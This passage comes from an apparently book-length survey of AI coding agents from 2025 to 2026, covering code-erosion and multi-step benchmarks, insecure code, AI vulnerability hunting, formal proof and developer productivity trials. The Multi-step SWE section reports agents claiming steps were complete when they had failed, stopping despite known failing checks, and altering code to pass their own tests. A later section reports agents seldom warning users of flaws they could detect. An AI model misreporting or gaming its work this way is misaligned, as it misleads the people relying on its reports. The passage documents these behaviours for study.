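erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the clinic's program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. One more function, with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, handles every kind of cancellation and has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If a programmer splits the big function into five with a complexity of 5 each, erosion drops to zero even though the program does the same thing as before. The measure is therefore a rough sign of how hard a program will be to change, not of whether it works.

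In one problem, Opus 4.7 expanded a function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, repeating nearly the same code for each of seven options. The average cost of a checkpoint also more than doubled between the start of a problem and the end. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured the code of 473 human Python projects at up to 30 points in each project's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
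|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average share of redundant or duplicated lines | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Cases in which erosion rose | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a change in a human project may be a small correction. The agents' programs were also new and small, and a single sprawling function counts for more in a small program. But the gap in average erosion remains when the agents' programs are compared with little-known hobby projects, which averaged 0.33, slightly less than the most popular projects.

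Human code decays too, as the 53 percent shows. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) connects the decay of agents' code with Lehman's old law that programs grow more complex unless somebody works to maintain their structure. In the main runs of SlopCodeBench, the agents' instructions were only to solve the problem, not to maintain the code's structure. When the instructions also listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. For most models, though, the code started out cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as before.

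GPT-5.5 didn't pass more tests when its code was cleaner, and the number of checkpoints it fully passed fell from 29 to 18. So erosion probably wasn't the main reason for its failures. Tangled code may take more than eight rounds of changes to do serious harm, or the formula may miss the kinds of tangle that matter most.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Each change in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) is much bigger. The paper's 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps, with a median of 8, and an agent gets two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua language, then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. In another, it moves an old web application through successive versions of its framework. The first step alone can be a large project. In a task to build an interpreter for the PHP language, the researchers' own solution to that step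 has about 37,000 lines.

Hidden tests grade every step, and most also check that earlier functions still work. An agent completes a task only if it passes every step. Zeng and colleagues tried to cheat their own grader. One of their programs stored its answers to repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for their genuine solution. To prevent this, the grader now changes the inputs every time.

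The table shows some of the nine tested models. The last column gives the share of tasks a model would complete if every task had eight steps and the model had the same chance of passing every step.

| Model | Steps passed | Tasks completed | Tasks completed at least once in four attempts | Expected from independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
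| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% | 0.03% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% | Almost 0 |

For Opus 5.5, independent steps would give 0.568^8, or 1.1 percent. Some tasks have fewer than eight steps, but even if all had only five, the result would be 5.9 percent, less than a third of the actual 18.5 percent. A model's successes must therefore cluster in some runs and its failures in others.

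The step-by-step results show the clustering directly. Across all nine models, steps passed 70.2 percent of the time after a passed step and 14.1 percent of the time after a failed one. Agents' own earlier mistakes must explain part of this gap. For example, if an agent breaks the Lua interpreter's arithmetic at the second step and never notices, arithmetic tests will still fail at the third.

But the same pattern would appear if agents inherited no errors and some tasks were harder than others. Suppose that, whatever happened at the previous step, the agent has a 78 percent chance of passing each step in 40 percent of runs, because the task suits it, and a 6 percent chance in the other 60 percent of runs. A passed step would still be a sign that the run is probably one of the easy ones. Steps would pass 71 percent of the time after a pass and 16 percent after a failure, almost exactly as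 in the real data. Combining nine models of very different skill has the same effect, because a passed step is more likely to come from a strong model.

Giving the agent a correct solution to all the earlier steps and measuring how often it passes the next one could separate the two explanations. Zeng and colleagues leave this experiment to future work, but SlopCodeBench results are a partial substitute. At about half of the checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests, it still failed an older one, because of either errors left from earlier stages or new damage to old functions. But it failed the new tests at 72 percent of checkpoints, regardless of how it did on the older ones.

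The timing of failures also suggests that the difficulty of the steps causes far more trouble than gradual deterioration of the code. In the first fifth of a Multi-step SWE task, when the models had little earlier work to build on, they failed 59 percent of the steps on average. In the last fifth they failed 72 percent. Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in 55 percent of its runs during the first fifth, and in 19 percent during the last. For every model, the steepest fall came between the first and second fifths. The comparison is rough because later steps may be inherently easier or harder.

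### How agents come to hand in faulty work

Running out of time can explain few of the failures in Multi-step SWE, where only 12 percent of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the available time, leaving well over an hour unused. Passing and failing attempts at the same step took about the same time.

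Zeng and colleagues read a sample of 2,157 final reports to find out why the agents had stopped. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, it named failing checks or missing functions and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Agents blamed the time limit in only 3 percent of the reports, and the remaining agents left no report.

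A client who relied on the agents' own reports would often be misled. When an agent reported success without reservations, the step still failed 57 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 65 percent for all steps. The better models' reports were more informative. When Opus 5.5 reported success without reservations, the step failed 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for all its steps, and it reported gaps in 68 percent of its failed steps. For Grok 4.7, 82 percent of steps with such reports failed, almost the same as its overall failure rate.

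The agents usually ran tests, but they stopped once the public tests or tests they had written themselves passed. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, its own tests will contain the same misunderstanding. For example, the clinic might forbid cancellations less than 24 hours before an appointment, and the agent might read this as allowing them at any time on the previous day. Its code and its test would then both accept a cancellation at 5 p.m. for an appointment at 9 the next morning, so the test would pass.

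Public tests can leave similar gaps. In a web page layout task, Fable 5.1's program passed every public test but gave floats, the boxes that text flows around, the wrong size. Two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

Attempts that passed the same steps differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. For a program that encrypts internet connections, a successful Opus 5.5 run found and built an independent set of conformance tests, then fixed the errors they exposed. A failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its program against only one other implementation. When GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, two kinds of web request went to the wrong place. Another run made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and reversed it.

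Sometimes the agent had the evidence and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max swapped two parts of an email command to pass a test it had written, although a standard it had been given showed the correct order. Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool that flagged 11 sections of its code, then judged them all acceptable.

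These are failures of judgement about when work is finished, and people make them too. They are easier for a client to reduce than a shortage of time. A firm could use one agent to build the program and another to write tests from the requirements alone, so that the two are less likely to share a misreading. The models can evidently do some tasks that they don't do reliably, since Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1 percent of attempts but completed 27.5 percent of tasks at least once. A client with a trustworthy test of the finished program could run the model several times and keep a version that passes. But on 38 of the 69 tasks, more than half, every attempt by every model failed.

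### Lanier's brittleness or an immature technology

Some of the low scores of 2026 come from graders that are as unforgiving as the software Lanier complained about. On MirrorCode, an agent that passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests gets the same score as one that writes nothing. The programs behind these scores mostly run and do their main job, but they produce a limited number of wrong results in less common cases. Whether they are good enough depends on what goes wrong. A clinic could tolerate a badly placed text box for a while, but not two patients booked into the same appointment slot.

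Lanier's suspicion that machines might take the same shortcuts as hurried programmers has more support. The agents in SlopCodeBench took such shortcuts when they were told only to solve the problem. Adding a paragraph of instructions more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, so at least part of the untidiness came from what people had asked for. The code kept deteriorating even with the added instructions, which is harder to explain this way.

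AI agents have improved much faster at building programs than at maintaining them. On MirrorCode, the best models went from an estimated 30 percent to 56 percent in about a year. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, showed much less improvement as of late November 2026. GPT-6 Astra fully passed the most checkpoints, 16.3 percent, but that was only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. If agents kept improving at writing new programs but stopped improving at changing them, that would be some of the best evidence yet for an intrinsic limit.

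The same leaderboard shows more progress on other measures. Opus 5.5 passed the main tests at 74 percent of checkpoints, up from a best of 67 percent in the original study. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote code in which 16 percent of lines were redundant or duplicated, a lower share than in the average human project. But its erosion was 0.56, slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. So newer models meet the main requirements more often and write less repetitive code, but they still concentrate complexity in a few functions and miss enough unusual cases to fail most checkpoints.

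The benchmark may also cause part of the plateau. Agents in SlopCodeBench never see the tests and must infer edge cases that the descriptions don't state. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but a reasonable programmer could still guess some of those cases wrong. OpenAI found that unfair tests had held down the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores from experienced programmers on the same problems would show how much room the models have to improve.

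Multi-step SWE avoids much of this uncertainty because its requirements come from published standards and the behaviour of real programs. It has no results for older models, so it can't show a trend. But Opus 5.5 completed 13 times as many tasks as Grok 4.7, and two systems from the same year would not differ this much if AI faced a fixed barrier to maintaining software. The kind of task closest to ordinary upkeep, of the four tested, is updating a program through successive versions of a standard, and no model succeeded in more than 9 percent of its attempts at this.

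If programs are cheap to build, some maintenance might eventually become unnecessary. Snorkel AI observes that small changes to agents' code often require a complete rewrite, because that is easier than extending the existing code. This would be a disaster for a human team, but it may be sensible for an agent that can rebuild a 16,000-line program overnight for $251. The old program can serve as the reference for the new one, as in MirrorCode. The clinic could replace its booking system every time the rules changed much. It would still need to move its patients' records safely and tell the agent which of the old program's behaviors the staff rely on and which are mistakes they have learned to put up with.

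## Insecure code, automated bug-finding and formal proof, 2025 to 2026

Most benchmarks for agents in 2026 test whether a program does what its users want. A program can pass such tests and still let intruders in. In the argument from slow software progress, the insecurity of existing software is a sign that AI will write software that is no more secure. Language models could plausibly reproduce the flaws in existing software, because they learned to program from it.

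### Code that works and code that is secure

A functional test for a clinic's booking system might check that a patient can see her own appointments, while a security test would check that she can't see anyone else's. A successful test attack proves that the program is insecure, but a program that passes might still be vulnerable to a different attack. Security scores are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of programs that are secure.

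*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on writing the server side of 28 small web applications, the part that stores data and answers requests, in each of 14 programming frameworks. Security specialists prepared test attacks for every application. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, 60 percent of the 392 it attempted. The smaller o3-mini, also from OpenAI, wrote the most programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, 35 percent. The attacks succeeded against about half of all working programs. Secure programs were on average only about 6 percent longer than insecure ones.

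Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on existing projects. Vibe coding means describing a program in everyday language and accepting the AI's code with little review. The researchers collected 186 features of open-source Python projects in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed each feature and asked agents to write it again. The agents got a general reminder to consider security but no mention of the particular risk. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent wrote working code for 57 percent of the features, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. In one case, its password check worked but let outsiders find out which usernames existed.

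Newer models write far more working code, but most of it is still insecure on tests of this kind. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks. For each vulnerability, agents had to rewrite the affected function, the whole file, and a larger part of the project as three separate tasks. The instructions didn't mention security. The six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 16.4 to 25.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 did best. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs a leaderboard called *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* that shows a similar gap.

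| Test | Tasks | Highest share that works | Highest share that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues, early 2025 | 392 web applications | 60% | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, late 2025 | 186 features | 57% | 12.9% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Real-world tasks | 84.9% | 24% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 450 tasks of three sizes | 91.3% | 25.1% |

The rows do not form a trend, because each test uses different tasks. They are also weak evidence of how AI compares with people. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human programmer had got wrong, so the original human code would score zero on their security tests. Wu and colleagues similarly started from known vulnerabilities and favoured the ones with complicated fixes. An agent that writes secure code for a quarter of such tasks may be better or worse than a typical programmer, and neither study had people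 attempt the same work.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the trend by running successive models from seven developers on the same 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest main model wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest one did. But at the first attempt, 13 percent of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28 percent of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure.

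Among all programs written by Google's models, the share that worked but were insecure had barely changed since Gemini 1.5 Pro, when it was about 31 percent. But the share that worked at all had risen from 69 to 94 percent. The share of working programs that were insecure therefore fell from about 44 to 30 percent, and the share of all programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38 to 66 percent. For OpenAI's models, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30 percent with GPT-4o to 10 percent with GPT-5, then rose slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some newer models also brought back kinds of flaw that their predecessors had mostly avoided, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its code safer.

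### Requirements nobody wrote down

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, points out that a model can get a low security score either because it cannot build the protection a program needs or because it did not identify the need. In the second case, the problem lies partly in the request.

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that missing requirements matter a great deal. They grouped the tasks by the kind of defence that the code needed and pooled the results of all six agents:

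| Kind of weakness | Tasks with working, secure code |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Commands or code hidden in user input | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Checking of input | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Careful coding prevents many memory errors, whatever the program is for, but nobody can tell from the code alone which information is private. If a clinic asks an agent for a page listing the day's bookings, the agent has to work out that receptionists may see patients' names but perhaps not the reasons for their visits.

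Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure code from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while its share of working code fell by only 1.5 points. The model must therefore have been able to write secure code for many of the tasks it had failed. Two of the other three models tested this way gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The reminder hardly helped with private information and forbidden destinations, where a general request for security does not specify the rule the agent must follow.

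More specific instructions also help. Farinha cites the published BaxBench scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote working, secure code for 56 percent of the tasks without a reminder and 69 percent when the prompt named the weaknesses that the tests would check. That removed a little over a quarter of the failures, and the rest came from code that did not work or from protections that the model got wrong even when told about the weaknesses.

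Farinha also gave agents security requirements from a manual he had written. In one experiment with 28 applications, the share of working programs that withstood the attacks rose from 65 to 86 percent. But fewer programs passed the functional tests, so the number that passed both kinds of test rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the failures came from stricter code. For instance, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the benchmark's test used a shorter one. Such a rule may be sensible, but the benchmark did not require it, and a client might not want it either.

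### How old flaws pass into new code

Agents also repeat mistakes from their training data. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did this even more often, although it had the highest overall score. Training a model to predict code does not teach it to leave out a flaw that most copies of the code contain. Later training that rewards passing tests does not correct this unless the tests cover security.

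The code around the agent's own work has a more direct influence. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, isolated this influence with an experiment on five widely used C and C++ projects. They removed code in which a known memory error had occurred and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check.

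All five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when similar code in the project was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the security error in 91 percent of its attempts with secure examples and in 42 percent with insecure ones. Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap. Telling them to be careful with existing code narrowed it, but no instruction removed it.

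The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need the older code to do its work. In a second experiment, agents added a new web application to a folder that already held several unrelated ones. The share of new applications that were both working and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing ones were insecure and rose by an average of 4.4 when they were secure.

The researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code just after writing it, and the agents identified the error in about 70 percent of cases. But they rarely mentioned it without being asked. Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8 percent of its flawed programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The agents mostly explained that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations are not always reliable accounts of what a model did, but these are consistent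 with the experiment.

A company could use this by adding a review step. If an agent writes a flaw into half of its programs, then finds and correctly repairs 70 percent of the flaws, 15 percent of the programs remain flawed. Different models also make different mistakes. The best model in Wu and colleagues' study secured 113 of the 450 tasks, but 198 were secured by at least one of the six models, so a second model might catch what the first one missed.

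Well-designed programming tools help prevent security mistakes by AI as well as by people, which fits Google's experience with memory-safe languages in Android. Santos de Moura and colleagues included tasks in which a program checks the digital signature that shows who issued a login. Among the working programs, 73 percent of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4 percent of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which type of signature to accept before it will check one, while the tools used in the other languages allow the programmer to leave this out.

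So AI builders pick up insecurity from existing software through memory, examples and requests that leave out the rules. None of these is a limit on what AI can write. One sentence or one safer library made large differences, which is evidence against such a limit, at least for the more common flaws.

### AI that finds and repairs old flaws

AI has also become good at finding vulnerabilities in code that people wrote. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the competition. Team Atlanta won the final, and the teams' systems are available as open source (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

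For the final, the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of them and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes per repair on average. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and repaired 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the 6 in C.

DARPA puts the cost of a successful task at about $152, but these tasks include steps short of a repair, such as demonstrating that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. The cost per repair is higher partly because the teams were competing, so several of them paid to search the same code.

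The search for vulnerabilities covered far more software in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

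Anthropic wrote in May that the delay now lay in confirming vulnerabilities, telling the software's maintainers and fixing the flaws, rather than in finding them. The blog Build Fast with AI (2026) reports in *Project Glasswing* that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, and that outside security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6 percent. If that rate held for all the findings, about 2,200 would be false alarms, which volunteer maintainers would have to investigate to rule out. The rate may not hold, because the firms may not have chosen their sample at random.

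Large organisations can keep up better. Mozilla fixed 271 of the vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to the same blog. Skilled people had already examined Firefox for years, so even well-studied software can contain many flaws, but a well-staffed team can remove them quickly.

Finding and fixing security bugs has also become cheap. In November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests both skills, succeeded 80 percent of the time at $3.66 per test. MiMo V2.6 Flash reached 75 percent at 5 cents per test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76 percent, although it wrote working, secure code for only a quarter of Wu and colleagues' tasks when nobody mentioned security. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast is consistent with agents being able to recognise flaws in their own code when asked to look.

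Whether software becomes safer overall depends on how quickly new flaws arrive as well as how quickly people remove them. If both rates are steady,

flaws present = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years

A company that adds 40 vulnerabilities a year to its code, each lasting 2.5 years on average, has about 100 at any time. If agents let it write three times as much code with the same number of vulnerabilities per line, it adds 120 a year, and the total stays at 100 only if the average lifetime falls to ten months. If AI cuts the lifetime to three months, the total falls to 30.

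The two rates also affect each other. If agents copy flaws from the code around them, as Sun and colleagues found, each flaw a company removes leaves one fewer example to copy. Cleaning old code before agents add to it would therefore reduce both numbers on the right-hand side. If a company let agents write code without reviewing or cleaning anything, both numbers would rise, because each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent.

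### Attackers with the same tools

Anyone who can find a vulnerability can also misuse it. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of them made services unavailable or gave attackers access to organisations' systems, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco (*Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they did not rely on new kinds of weakness.

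UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that many of the weaknesses come from technical debt, meaning work on a system that its owners have put off for years. The NCSC warned that it can now take attackers only minutes to find weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years. It also said that AI had not made established protections obsolete.

The centre's annual review, published earlier that month, drew the same conclusion about a longer period. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* quotes its statement that AI "did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them". From September 2025 to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC helped with 337 of them and judged 80 to be nationally significant. The review also describes a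 government project that used AI to search the state's code and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities in its trial.

This evidence strongly supports the premise that existing software is insecure. It gives much weaker support to the claim that no one can build secure software, because owners could have removed many of these weaknesses with measures that have been available for years. They had not judged the work worth its cost. Leaving a weakness alone often cost them nothing when it was likely to stay hidden, but now that attacks are cheaper, owners can't reasonably count on that. Companies that once tolerated a steady rate of defects may now pay for a lower one.

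In the short run, attackers may still gain more. An attacker can use a weakness as soon as AI finds it, whereas a defender has to confirm it, fix it without breaking anything else and install the fix on every affected machine. Old equipment that nobody can update will stay exposed however good AI becomes at writing patches.

### A small specification and its proof

Formal verification, unlike testing and searching, can show that a whole class of flaws is absent. It starts with an exact specification.

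Suppose the clinic's program stores its bookings as a numbered list of slots, each either empty or holding a patient's name. A function called "book" should put patient p into slot s. A first attempt at a specification has one condition that must hold before the function runs and one that must hold afterwards:

before: slot s is empty

after: slot s contains p

This looks complete, but a function that puts p into slot s and erases every other booking would satisfy it. The specification needs another condition:

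after: every slot other than s contains what it contained before

If the code is the single instruction "put p into slot s", the proof is short. The instruction changes slot s to p, satisfying the first condition, and changes nothing else, satisfying the second. This argument holds for any number of slots, so nobody has to test each one.

Most programs contain loops, which need an extra step in the proof. Suppose another function finds the first empty slot by checking each slot in order, starting at slot 0. To prove that it skips no empty slot, the programmer states an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that every slot before the current one is full.

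The invariant is true at the start, because there are no slots before slot 0. The loop moves on only if the current slot is full, so the invariant is still true after each move. When the loop stops, the current slot is empty and every earlier slot is full, so the current slot is the first empty one. The programmer must also prove that the loop stops if the list has no empty slots, for example by making it stop at the end of the list.

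A computer can check each step of such a proof. Finding the right invariants is harder, and for a large program it used to take skilled people years.

### The price of a proved program

The best-known example is seL4, the small central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code met its specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the roughly 8,700 lines of code. Designing and writing seL4 took a little over two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including developing tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

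Automating a share s of the labour multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − s). Proof made up about 90 percent of the total labour on seL4, so if AI did all of it and people did the rest as before, productivity at building proved software would rise tenfold. Brooks thought no single tool could bring a gain that large to software as a whole. Excluding the work on reusable tools, the proof took about 11 person-years, and automating it would still raise productivity about sixfold.

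By 2025, AI could do much of this work for small programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests how well models can write code and prove that it meets a formal specification. It uses three proof-checking systems: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose checker completes many proofs automatically if the programmer supplies hints such as invariants. Verus does the same for Rust programs. Lean, which mathematicians also use, generally requires more detailed proof steps.

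| Set of tasks | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: adding the missing hints to programs in Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Verina: code and proof in Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verina: code and proof in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| FVAPPS: 4,006 tasks in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The first row shows the easiest kind of task because the program already exists. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training AI for this work, distinguishes such tasks from those that require writing both the program and the proof. It also uses a benchmark in which a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing project. This is closer to maintenance, where a code change can invalidate an existing proof.

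Ordinary tests pass some incorrect programs, but a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof. An agent can therefore make as many attempts as its owner will pay for without the checker accepting a program that violates the specification. Extra attempts help less if they all fail on the same tasks. On the Lean tasks, nine models together solved only 3.8 percentage points more than GPT-5 did alone.

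These results come from 2025 models, and AI has since become much better at proof. In 2026, it produced long machine-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics, which are much harder to find than most proofs that ordinary programs need. The length and difficulty of a proof are therefore becoming poor reasons to expect software to stay unproved.

Progress in mathematics does not carry over completely to software verification. A famous conjecture usually fits in a few lines, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. The top-level specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code, and somebody had to decide what belonged in it. In the vericoding tasks, people had already supplied the specifications.

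### What a proof leaves out

If AI can prove its own programs correct, that may partly answer Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends. A proof removes one cause of brittleness, the small coding mistake that makes a program crash or give a wrong result in a case nobody tested. It also avoids Parnas's objection to testing, because it covers every input.

But the proof covers only what the specification describes. The specification for "book" assumes that slot s is empty when the function starts. If two patients request the same slot at the same moment, the program may check both requests before it records either one, and the second booking overwrites the first. The proof is still valid, because it doesn't apply to the second request once the slot is no longer empty. A proof can rule out double bookings only if the specification describes what happens when requests overlap.

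A program also depends on hardware and people. The original proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware worked as its makers described and that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Proofs can cover a compiler, and later work on seL4 removed some of these assumptions. But no proof can guarantee that a memory chip will not fail or that a receptionist will not choose the wrong patient from a list.

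A proved program can be brittle because its specification requires it to be. If the specification for a clinic's program allows dates of birth in only one format, the proof guarantees that the program will reject all others. If the clinic later introduces joint appointments, the old specification becomes wrong, and the proof guarantees that the unchanged program will behave in a way that nobody wants.

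The security results show the same gap. Agents did worst at protecting private information, because nobody had told them which information was private. A proof would not have helped, since a program can satisfy a specification that omits the rule and still leak the information. This is Brooks's old objection about errors in the specification. As proofs become easier to produce, finding those errors becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

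Defenders of formal methods can reply that AI can help with specifications too. An agent could look for absurd programs that satisfy the specification, such as the one that erases all the other bookings, and add conditions until the specification rules them all out. It could turn each condition into an example that the clinic's staff would understand: "If two people ask for the last slot, the first request gets it and the second person sees an apology. Is that right?" It could also compare the specification with privacy law and similar clinics' rules. The agent could do all this without already knowing what the staff want, and it would catch many omissions that a busy programmer might miss.

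The evidence so far is mixed. In Farinha's experiment, the agents received requirements selected from each task's description, without information about the test attacks. Their working programs were about as secure as those written with the weaknesses named in advance, although 28 applications are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. The result suggests that software can supply many of the missing requirements from general knowledge.

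Zhao and colleagues had an agent identify the likely security risks itself before writing code. It chose about seven kinds of weakness per task, when usually only one was relevant, and still missed the relevant one in at least a third of cases. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 11.8 to 14.5 percent, but the share that worked at all fell from 57 to 50 percent. The agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, and newer models may do better.

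When filling an omission requires a choice that only the clinic can make, an agent can ask early and then prove that the program follows the clinic's answer. If the clinic later changes its mind, the agent can revise the code and search for a new proof without years of human work, which makes the change much easier than it was for seL4.

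## What happened when organisations used coding agents, 2025 to 2026

In a 2025 survey by DORA, a research group at Google, 90 percent of the technology professionals who responded used AI at work, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). If AI saves labour, such wide use should have begun to speed up software productivity growth, which has been slow. Whether this has happened is hard to tell, because the best experiments are small and the largest data sets measure activity rather than finished work.

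### METR's trials with experienced developers

The most careful early test was a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

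The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. The AI also lacked undocumented knowledge about the projects.

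The trial covered only 16 people, all working on large, old projects they knew far better than most employees know their company's code. Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21 and 56 percent, but on artificial tasks. In one of them, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Larger field studies had found that output rose by 14 to 51 percent, measured by lines of code or number of changes.

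Such measures can rise without any gain in productivity. In METR's trial, developers using AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for work expected to take the same time. They also took 19 percent longer, so a company measuring productivity in lines per hour would have recorded a gain of about 24 percent even though the work was slower.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks the following February. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both include zero. An 18 percent cut in time makes a developer 22 percent more productive, which equals about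 seven years of progress at the rate Reifer found in American commercial projects.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

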